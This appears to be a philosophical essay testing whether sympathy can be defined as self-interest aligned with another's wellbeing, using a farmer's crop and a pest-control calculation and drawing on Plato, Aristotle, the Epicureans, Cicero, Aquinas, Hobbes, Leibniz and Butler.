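# Can sympathy be defined as self-interest aligned with another's wellbeing?

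## The definition and the cultivated crop

Sympathy is concern for how another is faring. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about what this concern is. One recurring answer is that sympathising with someone means knowing how they are faring and having an interest of one's own in their wellbeing. If that is right, sympathy requires neither a special feeling nor selflessness, and any being that can recognise its own advantage could have it.

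An informal version of the proposal appeared on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. There, MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Sympathetic Minds* reopened for comment a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, on whether artificial minds would feel sympathy. One of the two readers who replied, byrnema, first distinguished empathy from sympathy. Byrnema used "empathy" to mean feeling what another feels by imagining oneself in their place, and "sympathy" to mean knowing that the other must feel bad, and caring about it, without sharing the feeling. Byrnema tried to sympathise with coworkers rather than empathise, to stay friendly without getting worn out.

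From this, byrnema inferred that any intelligent being sympathises with another whenever its own interests are "aligned with the other's well-being". The same comment tested this inference on an awkward case. People look after the health of the crops they grow and get rid of whatever threatens them, and byrnema asked whether this makes them "sympathetic" to the crops. The other reader, torekp, accepted the definitions but doubted that empathy has to be tiring, and did not discuss the crop example.

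The inference depends on the meaning of "care". A farmer cares about mildew much as an investor cares about interest rates, because money depends on it. A woman whose brother is ill seems to care about his illness in a different way. Byrnema's definition of sympathy seems to require the sister's kind of caring, but the inference assumes only the investor's kind.

The *alignment definition* is the proposal that A is sympathetic to B whenever B's wellbeing serves A's self-interest. This gives only a sufficient condition. A full definition also requires the converse, that A is sympathetic to B only when B's wellbeing serves A's self-interest. A definition is *too wide* if it includes cases that are not sympathy, and *too narrow* if it excludes cases that are. The crop is meant to show that the definition is too wide. To argue that it is too narrow, we can use a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia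 of Philosophy's *Altruism*, in which a parent takes steps now so that small children will prosper long after the parent's death. The parent will not be alive to see the result and cannot know whether it will come about. The children's later prosperity brings the parent no pleasure or profit, yet few would deny that the parent is concerned for them.

Byrnema's account of sympathy also included knowledge of how the other is affected. The alignment definition omits this condition and would be better with it restored. A commuter gets to work on time because the bus driver is in good health, but may never have thought about the driver, and nobody would call that sympathy. Requiring A to know how B fares excludes the commuter, but not the farmer, who walks the field every week and knows its condition very well.

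### Two senses of "sympathy"

Writers use "sympathy" both for sharing a feeling and for caring about someone, and it is harder to tell which they mean in older texts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* finds at least four meanings in David Hume alone: the communication of feeling from one person to another, the contagion of feeling without attention to the other person, the power of suggestion, and something close to benevolence. Hume could not use "empathy" for any of these, because the word entered English only in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener coined it to translate the German *Einfühlung*. Recent writers mostly distinguish the two as Malbois (2023) does in *What is Sympathy?*, defining empathy as feeling with another and sympathy as feeling for another.

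In the alignment definition, sympathy means caring about someone. This differs from sharing their feelings, which can even get in the way of helping. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite pass by a man whom robbers have left for dead. One reading in the Internet Encyclopedia's entry is that they do so because his suffering overwhelms them, in which case they shared his distress without helping him.

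### Wellbeing, self-interest and ultimate desires

*Wellbeing* is what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Something can be good without being good for the thing that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer's serenity, which is a good thing but not good for the painting. Philosophers dispute whether wellbeing consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in a list of goods that benefit a person whether wanted or not. *Self-interest* is the same notion applied to oneself, so A's self-interest is what makes A's own life go better.

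The alignment definition is worth discussing only if "self-interest" means A's own benefit, not whatever A happens to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) illustrates the problem with the looser usage through two soldiers. One throws himself on a grenade to save the others; the other pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want to do, so on the looser usage both act equally from self-interest, and the word no longer distinguishes them. The alignment definition would have the same problem. Anyone who wanted B to fare well would automatically have an "interest" in B's faring well, so the definition would reduce to the tautology that people who care about others care about others.

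Interests, unlike motives, are facts about who benefits from what. To describe motives, philosophers distinguish ultimate desires from instrumental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief produce a new desire to go to Main Street. This new desire is instrumental because the person has it only as a means to something else. A chain of such desires must start with an *ultimate desire*, a desire for something for its own sake, or it would be circular or endless. The farmer's desire for an income might lead to a desire for a healthy crop, then for a fungicide, then for the keys to the truck, in which case the desire for a healthy crop is instrumental.

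*Concern for another's own sake* is an ultimate desire that the other fare well. *Psychological egoism* is the view that nobody has such a desire, because every ultimate desire is for some benefit to oneself. Its defenders can explain much apparent kindness as self-interest. In a story that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells, Abraham Lincoln was arguing for the view when he broke off to rescue some drowning piglets. Told that he had refuted himself, he reportedly answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow to her worry. If such replies work and psychological egoism is true, there is no concern for another's own sake to contrast with the farmer's interest in the crop, and something like the alignment definition may be the most that anyone can say for sympathy. If psychological egoism is false, sympathy could instead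 be defined as concern for another's own sake.

### How one party's good can depend on another's

"Aligned" is a loose word, and the alignment definition changes a good deal with the way one takes it.

On the weakest reading, the two interests merely coincide. Rain fills a farmer's pond and waters a neighbour's orchard, so both do well in the same years. But the farmer benefits from the rain, not the orchard, and would lose nothing if beetles destroyed the orchard in a wet year. Coincidence therefore does not meet the definition as stated, which requires B's wellbeing itself to serve A's interest. It would meet a looser definition that required only that A and B tend to do well together.

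In *instrumental alignment*, B's wellbeing causes a separate benefit to A, as a healthy crop brings a farmer income. A could in principle get that benefit from another source.

In *constitutive alignment*, B's wellbeing is part of A's good, as when B's happiness makes A happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on altruism uses breakfast to illustrate the difference between what makes up a good and what one needs to get it. Breakfast consists of cereal and juice, while spoons and glasses are only needed to eat it. The crop is like the spoon, a means to the farmer's good, whereas for a mother who is happy because her son is happy, his happiness seems more like the cereal.

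How literally to take this is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing allows that my wellbeing may depend on yours but resists the claim that yours constitutes mine, since your wellbeing concerns how your life goes for you. On that view, the mother's good is her own gladness, and her son's happiness is what she is glad about. Even so, she differs from the farmer, who could lose his harvest and be no worse off if someone paid him its price. No payment would give the mother back the good she had in her son's happiness, though it might buy her other goods.

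### The field in figures

Suppose a healthy field is worth 100 to a farmer and a blighted one 40, and blight has appeared. Treatment costs 20 and works. The farmer ends with 80 if he treats the field and 40 if he doesn't, so he treats it. A passer-by who saw him spraying at dawn, anxious about every spotted leaf, might well call him devoted to his plants.

If the price of treatment rises to 70, treating the field leaves the farmer with 30 and doing nothing still leaves him with 40, so he lets the crop rot. Only the price has changed; the blight is the same, the treatment would work as well as before, and the plants' condition matters to them as much as it did, if it matters to them at all. The plants' health is worth 60 to the farmer, the difference between a good field and a bad one, so he will spend at most 60 to protect it.

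Insurance has the same effect even if the price of treatment doesn't change. If a policy pays the farmer the 60 he would lose to blight, a blighted field is worth as much to him as a healthy one, so he has no reason to spend even the original 20 on treatment.

| Situation | Farmer's return if he treats | Farmer's return if he does not | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment costs 20 | 80 | 40 | Treats |
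| Treatment costs 70 | 30 | 40 | Lets the field rot |
| Treatment costs 20, insurance pays 60 for blight | 80 | 100 | Lets the field rot |

The figures are invented, but the rule behind them is ordinary agricultural advice. Entomologists have worked since 1959 with what they call the economic-injury level, which Alston (2011), in *Pest Management Decision-Making*, gives as the lowest density of a pest that will cause economic damage, or the amount of injury that justifies the cost of control. Seiter (2018), in *Integrated Pest Management*, computes it by dividing the cost of control by the money that control would save for each insect present:

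EIL = C / (V × I × D × K)

Here C is the cost of control, V the value of the produce, I the injury per insect, D the produce lost per unit of injury, and K the share of the injury that control prevents. Seiter's example is an imaginary beetle that damages five apples on a tree. Each damaged apple means half a pound lost, and a pound sells for $1.50, so each beetle costs the grower $3.75. Spraying costs $20 a tree and prevents 90 per cent of the damage, which saves about $3.38 per beetle. Dividing $20 by that saving gives 5.9, so spraying pays from about six beetles a tree. If the price of apples halves, the break-even point doubles to about twelve. A tree with eight beetles is then no longer worth spraying, although the beetles damage forty apples at either price.

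The advice also explains why such a grower can look so concerned for the crop. Pests multiply, so growers act before the losses match the cost of control. Seiter reports that for the soybean aphid, the two are equal at 674 insects per plant, but the recommended point for action is 250, about a week earlier. Because profit requires this early and careful attention, the attention is poor evidence of any motive beyond profit.

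### The separation test

The test applied to the farmer can be applied to any pair, A and B. In this *separation test*, we change the situation so that A's interest and B's wellbeing conflict, and see which one A follows. While treatment costs 20, a farmer who wants only income and a farmer who loves the plants behave the same way, so we can't tell them apart by watching them. Raising the price forces each farmer to choose between income and the plants' wellbeing.

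Suppose a second farmer would accept a loss of up to 5 to keep the plants healthy. At a price of 70 she too lets the field rot, because treating it would cost her 10 more than it brings in. At 62 she keeps treating it, at a loss of 2, while the first farmer stops. A failed test at 70 therefore shows that any concern for the plants is small, and only a price just above 60 can show whether there is any at all.

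People can also act from mixed motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism describes a driver who slows down near children both because she cares about them and because she does not want to be prosecuted. It also describes someone whose rule is never to do anything unless it is best for himself. He would follow his interest in every separation test, at 61 as surely as at 70. Yet when helping others doesn't conflict with his own interest, he might be glad of the good he does them and partly moved by it. The test measures only whether concern can outweigh interest, so it could miss concern like his.

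A farmer can also pass the test without being concerned for the plants. She may treat the field at 70 because she is thinking of next year's seed or of what the neighbours will say. Or she may simply enjoy the sight of a green field, and if that enjoyment is worth more than 10 to her, treating the field is in her interest. This is constitutive alignment, and a higher price does not distinguish it from concern, because her own good still rises and falls with the condition of the plants. Separating the two requires a case in which she will never learn how the plants fared, like that of the parent who provides for children after death. The simple crop example is therefore evidence against instrumental alignment as an account of sympathy, but it has little bearing on constitutive alignment.

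### Whether plants have any wellbeing

The crop example may not show that the alignment definition is too wide. Perhaps it seems absurd to say that the farmer sympathises with the wheat only because wheat has no wellbeing. The definition requires that B's wellbeing serve A's interest, so if B has none, the condition is never met. Byrnema's own wording gives some reason for this doubt. The original definition was about caring how someone feels, but the inference drawn from it was about wellbeing, which could more plausibly apply to a crop than feeling could.

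It is unclear whether a crop has wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on wellbeing prefers that word to "happiness" partly because it leaves open the possibility that a plant's life can be good for the plant, though the entry grants that calling a plant happy would stretch the language too far. Blight damages wheat, but it is harder to say whether the damage is bad for the wheat in the way illness is bad for a person, or only in the way rust is bad for a gate.

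One way to avoid the difficulty is to use a person as the example instead of a plant. Malbois describes a man, Sirius, who is afraid that his ex-partner will be hurt while wingsuit flying, because he needs the ex-partner to look after the children the following weekend. The ex-partner's life can clearly go well or badly, and Sirius knows of the danger and has a stake in the ex-partner's safety. Malbois nevertheless judges that he is not worried for the ex-partner's sake. His fear would probably fade if a grandparent offered to take the children, even though the flight would be just as dangerous.

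The case of Sirius makes it less likely that the wheat is the only problem with the farmer example. The example is still doubtful, since people may refuse to call the farmer sympathetic both because of the farmer's motive and because it is odd to sympathise with wheat at all. Recent philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can care for a plant for its own sake.

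## Sheep, wine and farms in ancient debates on friendship

Greek and Roman philosophers discussed the farmer's kind of care more than two thousand years before byrnema did, using fields, sheep, wine and cattle as examples. They mostly agreed that people look after such things for what they get out of them, but disagreed about what this implies about people's care for one another. Some thought that rulers care for their subjects only as shepherds care for sheep, for what they can get from them. Others thought that friendship must differ in kind from such care. The Epicureans, who held that everyone seeks their own pleasure, tried to show that friendship could rest on self-interest and still be real friendship.

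### The shepherd and his wage

In Plato's *Republic*, the example of the shepherd is used by Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who defines justice as the advantage of the stronger. Socrates objects that rulers make mistakes and sometimes give orders that harm themselves. Thrasymachus answers that a ruler in the precise sense never errs, just as a physician who misjudges a case is not a physician in that respect. Socrates replies that a physician in this sense is a healer and not a moneymaker, so medicine considers the good of the body, horsemanship the good of horses, and ruling the good of the ruled.

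Thrasymachus replies to Socrates that shepherds fatten and tend their flocks for their own good or their masters', and that rulers think of their subjects in the same way. Such a shepherd meets the alignment definition, even with the condition of knowledge restored, because he knows how the sheep are doing and gains when they do well. Yet Thrasymachus takes it as obvious that the shepherd does not care about the sheep for their own sake.

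Socrates answers that Thrasymachus has abandoned the precise sense of "shepherd" and described a diner looking forward to a feast, or a trader with stock to sell. A shepherd's only task, as a shepherd, is to provide what is best for the flock. Socrates then argues that each craft has its own product, distinct from the earnings of the person who practises it. Medicine produces health, and navigation produces safety at sea. A pilot's health may improve on a voyage, but that does not make navigation a kind of medicine. In the same way, a doctor earns fees while treating patients, but the fees come from a separate craft, wage-earning, which the doctor practises alongside medicine.

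Socrates's reply concerns the aim of the craft, while Thrasymachus was talking about the motives of shepherds. The aim of a craft determines what counts as doing it well, so Socrates can explain why the insured farmer in the earlier example, who let the blight spread because the policy paid for it, farmed badly despite the profit. This does not show that farmers care about their wheat. On motive, Socrates's own evidence favours Thrasymachus. Socrates argues that ruling benefits the ruled, because nobody takes office willingly and rulers demand pay. But people who must be paid to look after others are not doing it out of concern for them alone.

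Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, defends the reply in his notes as a fair retort, because Thrasymachus had introduced the infallible craftsman, and anyone who substitutes an ideal for the actual man must do so consistently. Shorey also finds some truth about motives in the reply, since a good workman rarely thinks first of his pay. That may be true of workmen, but the division between crafts does not establish it.

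Sheep are also a harder case for Socrates than patients, because successful shepherding usually produces a fat sheep ready for slaughter, while successful medicine leaves the patient healthy. Socrates can say that slaughter serves the diner's interests and isn't part of the shepherd's craft, but then few actual shepherds practise the pure craft he describes. The owner benefits from the flock's health only until he sells or eats it.

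### Wishing wine well

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses wine to explain what friendship requires. People love what is good, pleasant or useful, but loving a lifeless thing such as wine is not friendship, because wine cannot love anyone back and it would be ridiculous to wish it well. At most, people want wine to keep so that they can have it themselves. But they ought to wish a friend good things for the friend's own sake. Aristotle calls this wish *goodwill*, and says friendship exists when two people have goodwill towards each other and both know it.

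The owner of a cellar is like the farmer, and the wine example has the same weakness as the wheat example. Wishing wine well may seem ridiculous only because wine has no life that could go well or badly.

Aristotle's discussion of goodwill in Book IX avoids this difficulty because it concerns people, who clearly have a wellbeing. He says that someone who wishes others to prosper because he hopes to get rich through them seems to have goodwill towards himself, not them. Aristotle therefore rejects instrumental alignment as an account of goodwill. On this view, Sirius, who feared for his ex-partner because he needed a childminder, would have goodwill only towards himself.

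Aristotle is less clear about friendships based on use, in which each person loves the other for some advantage. His definition in Book VIII allows friends to wish each other well because they find each other helpful, which suggests that such friends have goodwill, but in Book IX he denies that goodwill arises from usefulness. One way to reconcile the passages is to distinguish past help from hoped-for help. In Book IX he grants that a person who has received a benefit returns goodwill for it, as justice requires. A man may wish his neighbour well because the neighbour once lent him an ox, but if he does so in order to borrow the ox again, his goodwill is towards himself.

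### Whether Aristotle's friends are disinterested

Aristotle also holds that one's own happiness is the ultimate end of everything one pursues, which raises the question of whether his theory leaves room for concern independent of self-interest. Kim, in *Is Aristotelian Friendship Disinterested?*, reports that most commentators think it does. They rely on two of Aristotle's expressions, wishing goods for the other's sake and loving the other for himself. Some, including Julia Annas, accept that a person's own happiness justifies the friendship but deny that it is that person's motive. Kim argues that neither expression is good evidence for disinterested concern.

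Wishing someone well for their own sake may be disinterested, but it can be very weak. Aristotle says that spectators can suddenly feel goodwill towards a competitor but would take no trouble to help. Kim concludes that such goodwill gives nobody a reason to act and hardly counts as concern.

On Kim's reading of Aristotle, loving someone for himself means loving him for his virtue. Aristotle considers two childhood friends, one of whom grows into an excellent man while the other keeps the mind of a child. They no longer enjoy the same things and cannot share a life, so the friendship ends, and Kim takes Aristotle to approve. If the excellent man valued his friend's virtuous activity above all, he should stay and help his friend improve. He leaves because the friendship no longer supports his own virtuous activity, which is the main part of his happiness. Kim compares him to a top-ranked tennis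 player, who needs partners good enough to play with. This reason probably motivates him as well as justifying his choice, since it would be strangely unreflective to end a friendship on these grounds without ever thinking of them.

The argument shows why the excellent man would stop sharing his life with his friend, but not that he would stop caring what happens to him. A tennis player may find a stronger partner and still want the old one to recover from an operation, even if he had to give something up for it. Kim allows for this, claiming only that the two expressions are weak evidence of disinterested concern, not that Aristotle's friends lack it altogether.

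O'Keefe (2001), in *Is Epicurean Friendship Altruistic?*, reads Aristotle differently. A virtuous person values a friend's wellbeing for its own sake, and that wellbeing is also part of what makes the virtuous person's own life happy. This is constitutive alignment. Such friendship may be self-interested, but it is not purely self-regarding. On this reading, Aristotle's objection to the alignment definition is narrower than it first appears, because it applies to a man who hopes to get rich through others but not to a good man whose happiness includes his friend's.

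### Three Epicurean accounts of friendship

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and that each person ultimately seeks only his own. He thought the best pleasure was freedom from bodily pain and anxiety. His followers therefore explained admirable conduct by its benefits to the person who acted. Volk (2025), in *Cicero and Epicurus on Pleasure and Friendship*, describes a Roman commander who executed his own son for disobeying orders. A descendant, the Epicurean Torquatus, said that the commander was protecting the people because he knew that his own safety depended on theirs. Torquatus thus gave instrumental alignment as the whole motive for an act that others praised as selfless.

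Epicurus nevertheless praised friendship as the greatest thing wisdom provides for a happy life. In Cicero's *De Finibus*, Torquatus reports three ways Epicureans reconciled this praise with their theory.

The oldest account bases friendship on security. A life without friends is full of danger and fear, so it is reasonable to make friends. But we cannot keep a friendship unless we love our friends as much as ourselves. The wise man will therefore feel the same towards his friend as towards himself, and will work as hard for his friend's pleasure as for his own.

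Other Epicureans feared that this would cripple friendship. They held that people first seek each other's company for pleasure, but grow familiar through habit and come to love each other for their own sake, with no thought of advantage. They argued that if people grow attached through habit to temples, cities, exercise grounds, dogs and horses, they could do so more easily with human beings. Philosophers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries developed similar theories of how people come to love what they first valued for its use.

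A third group held that wise men make a compact to love their friends no less than themselves. Torquatus says this is possible and often happens, and that nothing contributes more to a pleasant life.

Only the account based on habit plainly abandons the claim that people ultimately seek their own pleasure. It resembles a surviving Epicurean maxim that every friendship is worth choosing for its own sake, although it begins in benefit. O'Keefe doubts that Epicurus wrote the maxim and suggests that a later follower did. Its wording is also uncertain, because the manuscript calls friendship a "virtue" and "worth choosing" is an editor's correction.

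### Cicero's farm and granaries

Cicero speaks for himself in the second book and attacks all three accounts. Against the account based on security, he defines love as wishing someone the greatest possible good fortune even if one gets none of it oneself. He then tests the Epicurean theory with a case in which advantage and friendship conflict. If the Epicurean abandons his friend, it was a poor sort of friendship, and if he stands by his friend, he acts against his own theory. He might stay loyal to protect his reputation, but then, Cicero says, he will wish his friend dead to be free of him. Cicero also considers the reply that a loving disposition is advantageous. Perhaps it is, but nobody has the disposition without loving, and love does not usually come from calculating advantages.

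Cicero answers the other two accounts more briefly. He welcomes the one based on habit because Epicureans who offer it concede that people can sometimes act rightly with no thought of pleasure. This is enough for his argument but, he adds, not for theirs, which requires pleasure to be everyone's only ultimate aim. He replies to the account based on a compact that if wise men can bind themselves to love their friends in this way, they can also bind themselves to love fairness, moderation and the other virtues for their own sake. The Epicurean claim that people value virtue only for its results would then fail too.

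Cicero next argues that if we value friends for the advantages they bring, we must prefer our farms and estates to even our closest friends. He asks Torquatus whether their friend Triarius, who is present, will be more useful to him than his granaries at Puteoli, a port on the Bay of Naples. Friends give protection, he says, but so do the laws. Generous spending secures the public's goodwill, and a moderately close friend is enough for sharing jokes and secrets.

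If a friend's help is worth 100 a year and a farm brings in 1,000, a man who cares only about the yield and must give up one of them will give up the friend. If he keeps the friend, something other than the yield matters to him. The argument therefore needs the premises that the farm is more useful than the friend and that a true friend would not exchange his friend for the farm. The list of substitutes only partly supports the first premise, because a moderately close friend is still a friend.

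The comparison appears again in Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods* (1.122, trans. H. Rackham, Loeb Classical Library). The speaker Cotta says that friendship based on our own profit would be "a mere bartering of selfish interests". He says we value meadows, fields and herds of cattle that way, whereas affection between human beings is disinterested. His main subject is the gods, who need nothing and so, he argues, must be even more capable of disinterested love. Cotta doesn't argue for the contrast between friends and property, so an Epicurean could simply deny it.

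In Cicero's later dialogue *De Amicitia*, the speaker Laelius argues from experience that friendship does not come from need. If it did, he says, the neediest people would be the best suited to it, but the people who most seek out friends are those who depend on nobody. He and his friend Scipio Africanus did not need each other, and although both gained a good deal from the friendship, neither entered it in hope of gain. This is one contented aristocrat's account of himself, and self-sufficient people may simply have more leisure for friends. Laelius also says that the entire profit of friendship lies in the love itself. Someone who favours constitutive alignment could accept that, because a profit that lies in loving a friend cannot be had from another source, such as a farm.

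### What an Epicurean can answer

An Epicurean can reject the premise that the farm is more useful. On this theory, people most need freedom from fear, and a full granary may give its owner more to fear. According to O'Keefe, Epicurus valued friends chiefly as a source of confidence about the future. One of his maxims is that we need our friends' help less than we need to be confident of it. When O'Keefe presented the argument, a listener asked why a rich man should not hire bodyguards instead. O'Keefe replies that bodyguards might betray him for better pay, so he can be more confident of friends.

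O'Keefe answers the charge of calculation by arguing that an Epicurean can choose a policy out of self-interest without consulting self-interest in every decision. The best policy is to give a friend's pleasures and pains the same weight as one's own, because only people who do this can have friends they trust. O'Keefe compares this Epicurean to someone who ultimately aims at the greatest total happiness but follows fixed rules because they have found that calculating case by case leads to mistakes.

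Suppose that a friend will lose 60 unless an Epicurean gives up 30 to help, and that the friendship gives the Epicurean 10 in security each year. If he expects the friendship to last five more years, abandoning the friend saves him 30 but loses him 50, so he will help even if he calculates each case separately. If he expects only two more years, abandoning the friend loses him just 20. Someone who calculates each case would then abandon the friend, but O'Keefe's Epicurean still helps, because his policy is to count the friend's 60 as fully as his own 30. He therefore passes a separation test that the farmer fails, although his only ultimate desire is for his own peace of mind.

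The policy does not meet all of Cicero's objections. O'Keefe takes "loving a friend as oneself" to mean treating him as well as oneself, and grants that many critics would find this too little to call love. A man who follows the policy could keep every promise to his friend and still, as Cicero said, wish him dead. Annas doubts that Epicurus held such a theory, because one of his maxims is to refer each action to the natural end, which for him is pleasure. O'Keefe replies that Epicurus aimed the maxim at people who chase wealth or fame and lose sight of the pleasure they wanted from them.

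A request Epicurus made as he was dying separates policy from concern more sharply. In a letter preserved by Diogenes Laertius, he asked his friend Idomeneus to look after the children of Metrodorus, a companion who had died some years earlier. Epicurus believed that the dead feel nothing, so he could expect no benefit from how the children fared after his death. The request is easy to understand if he cared about them. A defender of his theory can say that he was keeping to a lifelong policy, or that he enjoyed his last hours more for having made it.

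An Epicurean might have an easier time if he treated a friend's company or happiness as a pleasure in itself. Torquatus seems to do so when he says that we rejoice in our friends' joy as much as in our own. But Volk argues that strict Epicureans probably could not take this view, because they traced every mental pleasure to a past, present or expected bodily pleasure. A good conversation would then count as a pleasure only because of something else, such as the assurance of future help. Philodemus, an Epicurean of Cicero's time, apparently did count having friends as a pleasure in itself.

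Much of the evidence for the strict view comes from Cicero, who disliked the Epicurean school, but Volk thinks he reports it fairly. Cicero had studied with two heads of the school and had books that are now lost, and many of his readers knew the doctrine well enough to notice a distortion. If the strict view is right, Epicurus could offer only instrumental alignment, which is what Cicero criticized with the comparison to the farm.

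### Aquinas on wine and horses

In the *Summa Theologiae*, around 1270, Thomas Aquinas based a general distinction on Aristotle's example of wine. To love, he says, is to wish someone good, so every love has two objects, the good one wishes for and the person for whom one wishes it. We have *love of concupiscence*, or desire, for the good, and *love of friendship* for the person. People who say they love wine or a horse want its good for themselves, and Aquinas thinks it would be absurd to speak of friendship for either.

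The horse is a better example than the wine because a horse can be well or ill. Its owner may want it to be healthy, but only for his own sake. Aquinas would not have put the point quite this way, since he denies elsewhere that a creature without reason can, properly speaking, possess a good. The Epicureans who appealed to habit, by contrast, included dogs and horses among the things people come to feel affection for.

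The distinction also applies to friendships based on use. Aquinas says that in these a man does wish his friend some good, but wants that good for his own use, so the friendship falls short of the true kind. A merchant may sincerely want a supplier with a fever to recover. But if he wants this only so that deliveries can resume, he wants the supplier's health for his own sake, as the drinker wants wine.

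## Pleasure in another's happiness, from Hobbes to Adam Smith

The merchant in the last example wants the supplier with a fever to recover, but another supplier would do just as well. The sick supplier's daughter also wants him to recover, and she benefits too, but her benefit is her gladness at the recovery itself, which no other supplier could give her. This is constitutive alignment, and it looks much more like sympathy than the merchant's interest does. If all concern is of this kind, people can care about one another while ultimately seeking only their own good. Philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries disagreed about whether someone like the daughter is glad because she cares about her father, or cares about his health because she expects his recovery to make her glad.

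### Hobbes on pity

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes traced pity to people's fear for themselves. In *Human Nature* (1650), he defines it as "imagination or fiction of future calamity to ourselves", which arises when we see another person's calamity. He uses this definition to explain why we pity some people more than others. In his view, we pity the innocent most because their misfortune could strike anyone, and criminals less because we do not expect to suffer for great crimes. He also thinks people who believe they are safe from a calamity are hard-hearted towards its victims.

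Hobbes explains charity in a similar way. He says it consists in a man's awareness that he can fulfil other people's desires as well as his own, and that nothing gives him better proof of his own power. Hobbes counts parents' affection for their children as charity, but not most gifts to strangers, which he thinks are meant to secure friendship or peace.

Pity of this kind does not even meet the alignment definition. Someone who sees a neighbour's house burn down may start to worry about his own, but rebuilding the neighbour's house will not make his own any safer. His worry gives him a reason to guard against fire, not to help the neighbour.

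Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, attacked Hobbes's definition in the fifth of the *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). If Hobbes were right, he says, fear and compassion would be the same, and a fearful man would have the same character as a compassionate one. Yet people want others to treat a merciful man kindly when he falls on hard times, and do not feel this way about cowards.

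Butler then puts Hobbes's definition in place of the word "pity" in Hobbes's explanation of why we pity our friends more than other people. Hobbes would then be explaining why we fear our friends, which he cannot have meant. He might have meant that a friend's distress makes us more afraid for ourselves than a stranger's does, but that is doubtful, whereas nobody doubts that we pity our friends more. Butler also imagines a man who has forgotten that he is in danger until a noise reminds him. On Hobbes's account, the noise and a friend in distress would affect the man in the same way, by making him think of his own danger, but nobody feels compassion for a noise.

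Butler grants that the sight of distress often makes us glad of our own safety, or aware that we could suffer the same thing. Hobbes had noticed this gladness in people watching from shore as a ship struggles in a storm. But Butler counts only sorrow for the sufferer as compassion, and he thinks only this sorrow leads us directly to help.

These objections are stronger against *Human Nature* than against *Leviathan* (1651). In *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls pity grief "for the calamity of another" and says it is caused by imagining a similar calamity happening to oneself. Pity, unlike fear, is then about the other person. A man may grieve for a widower only because he has imagined losing his own wife, but he still grieves for the widower. The same chapter defines benevolence as a desire for another's good and does not mention power.

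### Leibniz's definition of love

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz defined love as "rejoicing in the happiness of another", or making another's happiness one's own. He had the definition by about 1671 and published it in 1693, in the preface to a collection of medieval documents. *Leibniz and the Amour Pur Controversy* (Roinila, 2013) traces it to an early memoir in which Leibniz says that nobody deliberately does anything except for his own good. On this view, we seek the good of those we love for the pleasure we get from their happiness.

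This seems to make love mercenary. Leibniz replies that there are two ways of wanting another's good. A master wants his servant to do well because he expects to gain something else from it, while a father wants his son to do well as if the son's good were his own. The father's pleasure comes directly from the son's good, and Leibniz holds that when something pleases us directly, we seek it for its own sake.

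The farmer who sprays his wheat for the income is like the master, because he delights in the money and not in the wheat's condition. A farmer who enjoys the sight of a healthy field is a harder case. Couturat points out in *The Logic of Leibniz* (translated 2014) that Leibniz used the same definition to explain the disinterested pleasure people take in beauty and works of art, so she might enjoy her field as other people enjoy a painting by Raphael. But she can love the wheat in the strict sense only if wheat can be happy, because love in that sense is delight in another's happiness.

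Leibniz thought his definition could settle a quarrel that broke out in France in 1697. The churchman François Fénelon had argued that perfect love of God is so free of self-interest that the soul does not care about its own salvation. His former mentor Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet answered that people can love God only out of a desire for their own happiness. The dispute lasted until the Pope condemned Fénelon's book in March 1699.

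Leibniz offered his definition to several correspondents, including Electress Sophie of Hanover, as a way to settle the dispute over disinterested love. On his definition, those who love God take pleasure in God's perfection, so their love is good for them even if they hope for no further reward. He compared a good definition to the little dust that stops a battle between bees in Virgil's poem. Couturat is less hopeful, because people can dispute a definition too. Fénelon, for instance, could have objected that he didn't mean a love that always includes one's own pleasure.

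Scholars still disagree about what Leibniz's definition implies. Roinila adopts the reading in Gregory Brown's *Disinterested Love* (2011), on which the father and the master both ultimately seek only their own pleasure and differ only in where they find it. Brown accepts that this leaves Leibniz no room for a desire for another's good that involves no concern for one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Ethics* instead distinguishes the object of a desire from the pleasure of satisfying it. On this reading, the father wants his son to do well, not the pleasure he feels when that happens.

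Leibniz's remarks support both readings. In one letter he says "we do all for our own good". Elsewhere he says someone who loves thinks of no pleasure of his own except what he can get from the loved one's happiness. If Brown is right, Leibniz's love is only constitutive alignment. On the other reading, the father's pleasure results from a concern he already has, which is the view Butler defended.

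### Butler's argument from food and stones

Butler's eleventh sermon, on love of one's neighbour, opposes the common assumption that looking after others means neglecting oneself. Butler distinguishes *self-love*, which is a person's general desire for his own happiness, from *particular affections*, which are desires for particular things such as food, honour, revenge or a friend's welfare. His argument has four steps:

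1. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and none for stones.
2. The pleasure of getting a thing therefore depends on a prior desire for that thing, and this desire is for the thing itself, distinct from the pleasure.
3. Love of our neighbour is one of these desires, and its object is our neighbour's good.
4. Anyone who takes pleasure in a neighbour's good must therefore already have wanted the neighbour to fare well.

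If this is right, the alignment definition reverses the order of explanation. The daughter has an interest in her father's recovery because it will make her happy, but it will make her happy only because she already wants him to recover. Her concern for him therefore cannot consist in that interest.

Butler anticipates the reply that her desire and her pleasure both belong to her, so she acts from self-love after all. He answers that every action comes from self-love in this loose sense. The same was true of both soldiers' actions in the grenade example. He adds that a person with self-love but no other desires would have nothing to enjoy. People can love themselves without limit and still be miserable, because happiness consists in getting things for which they have a particular desire.

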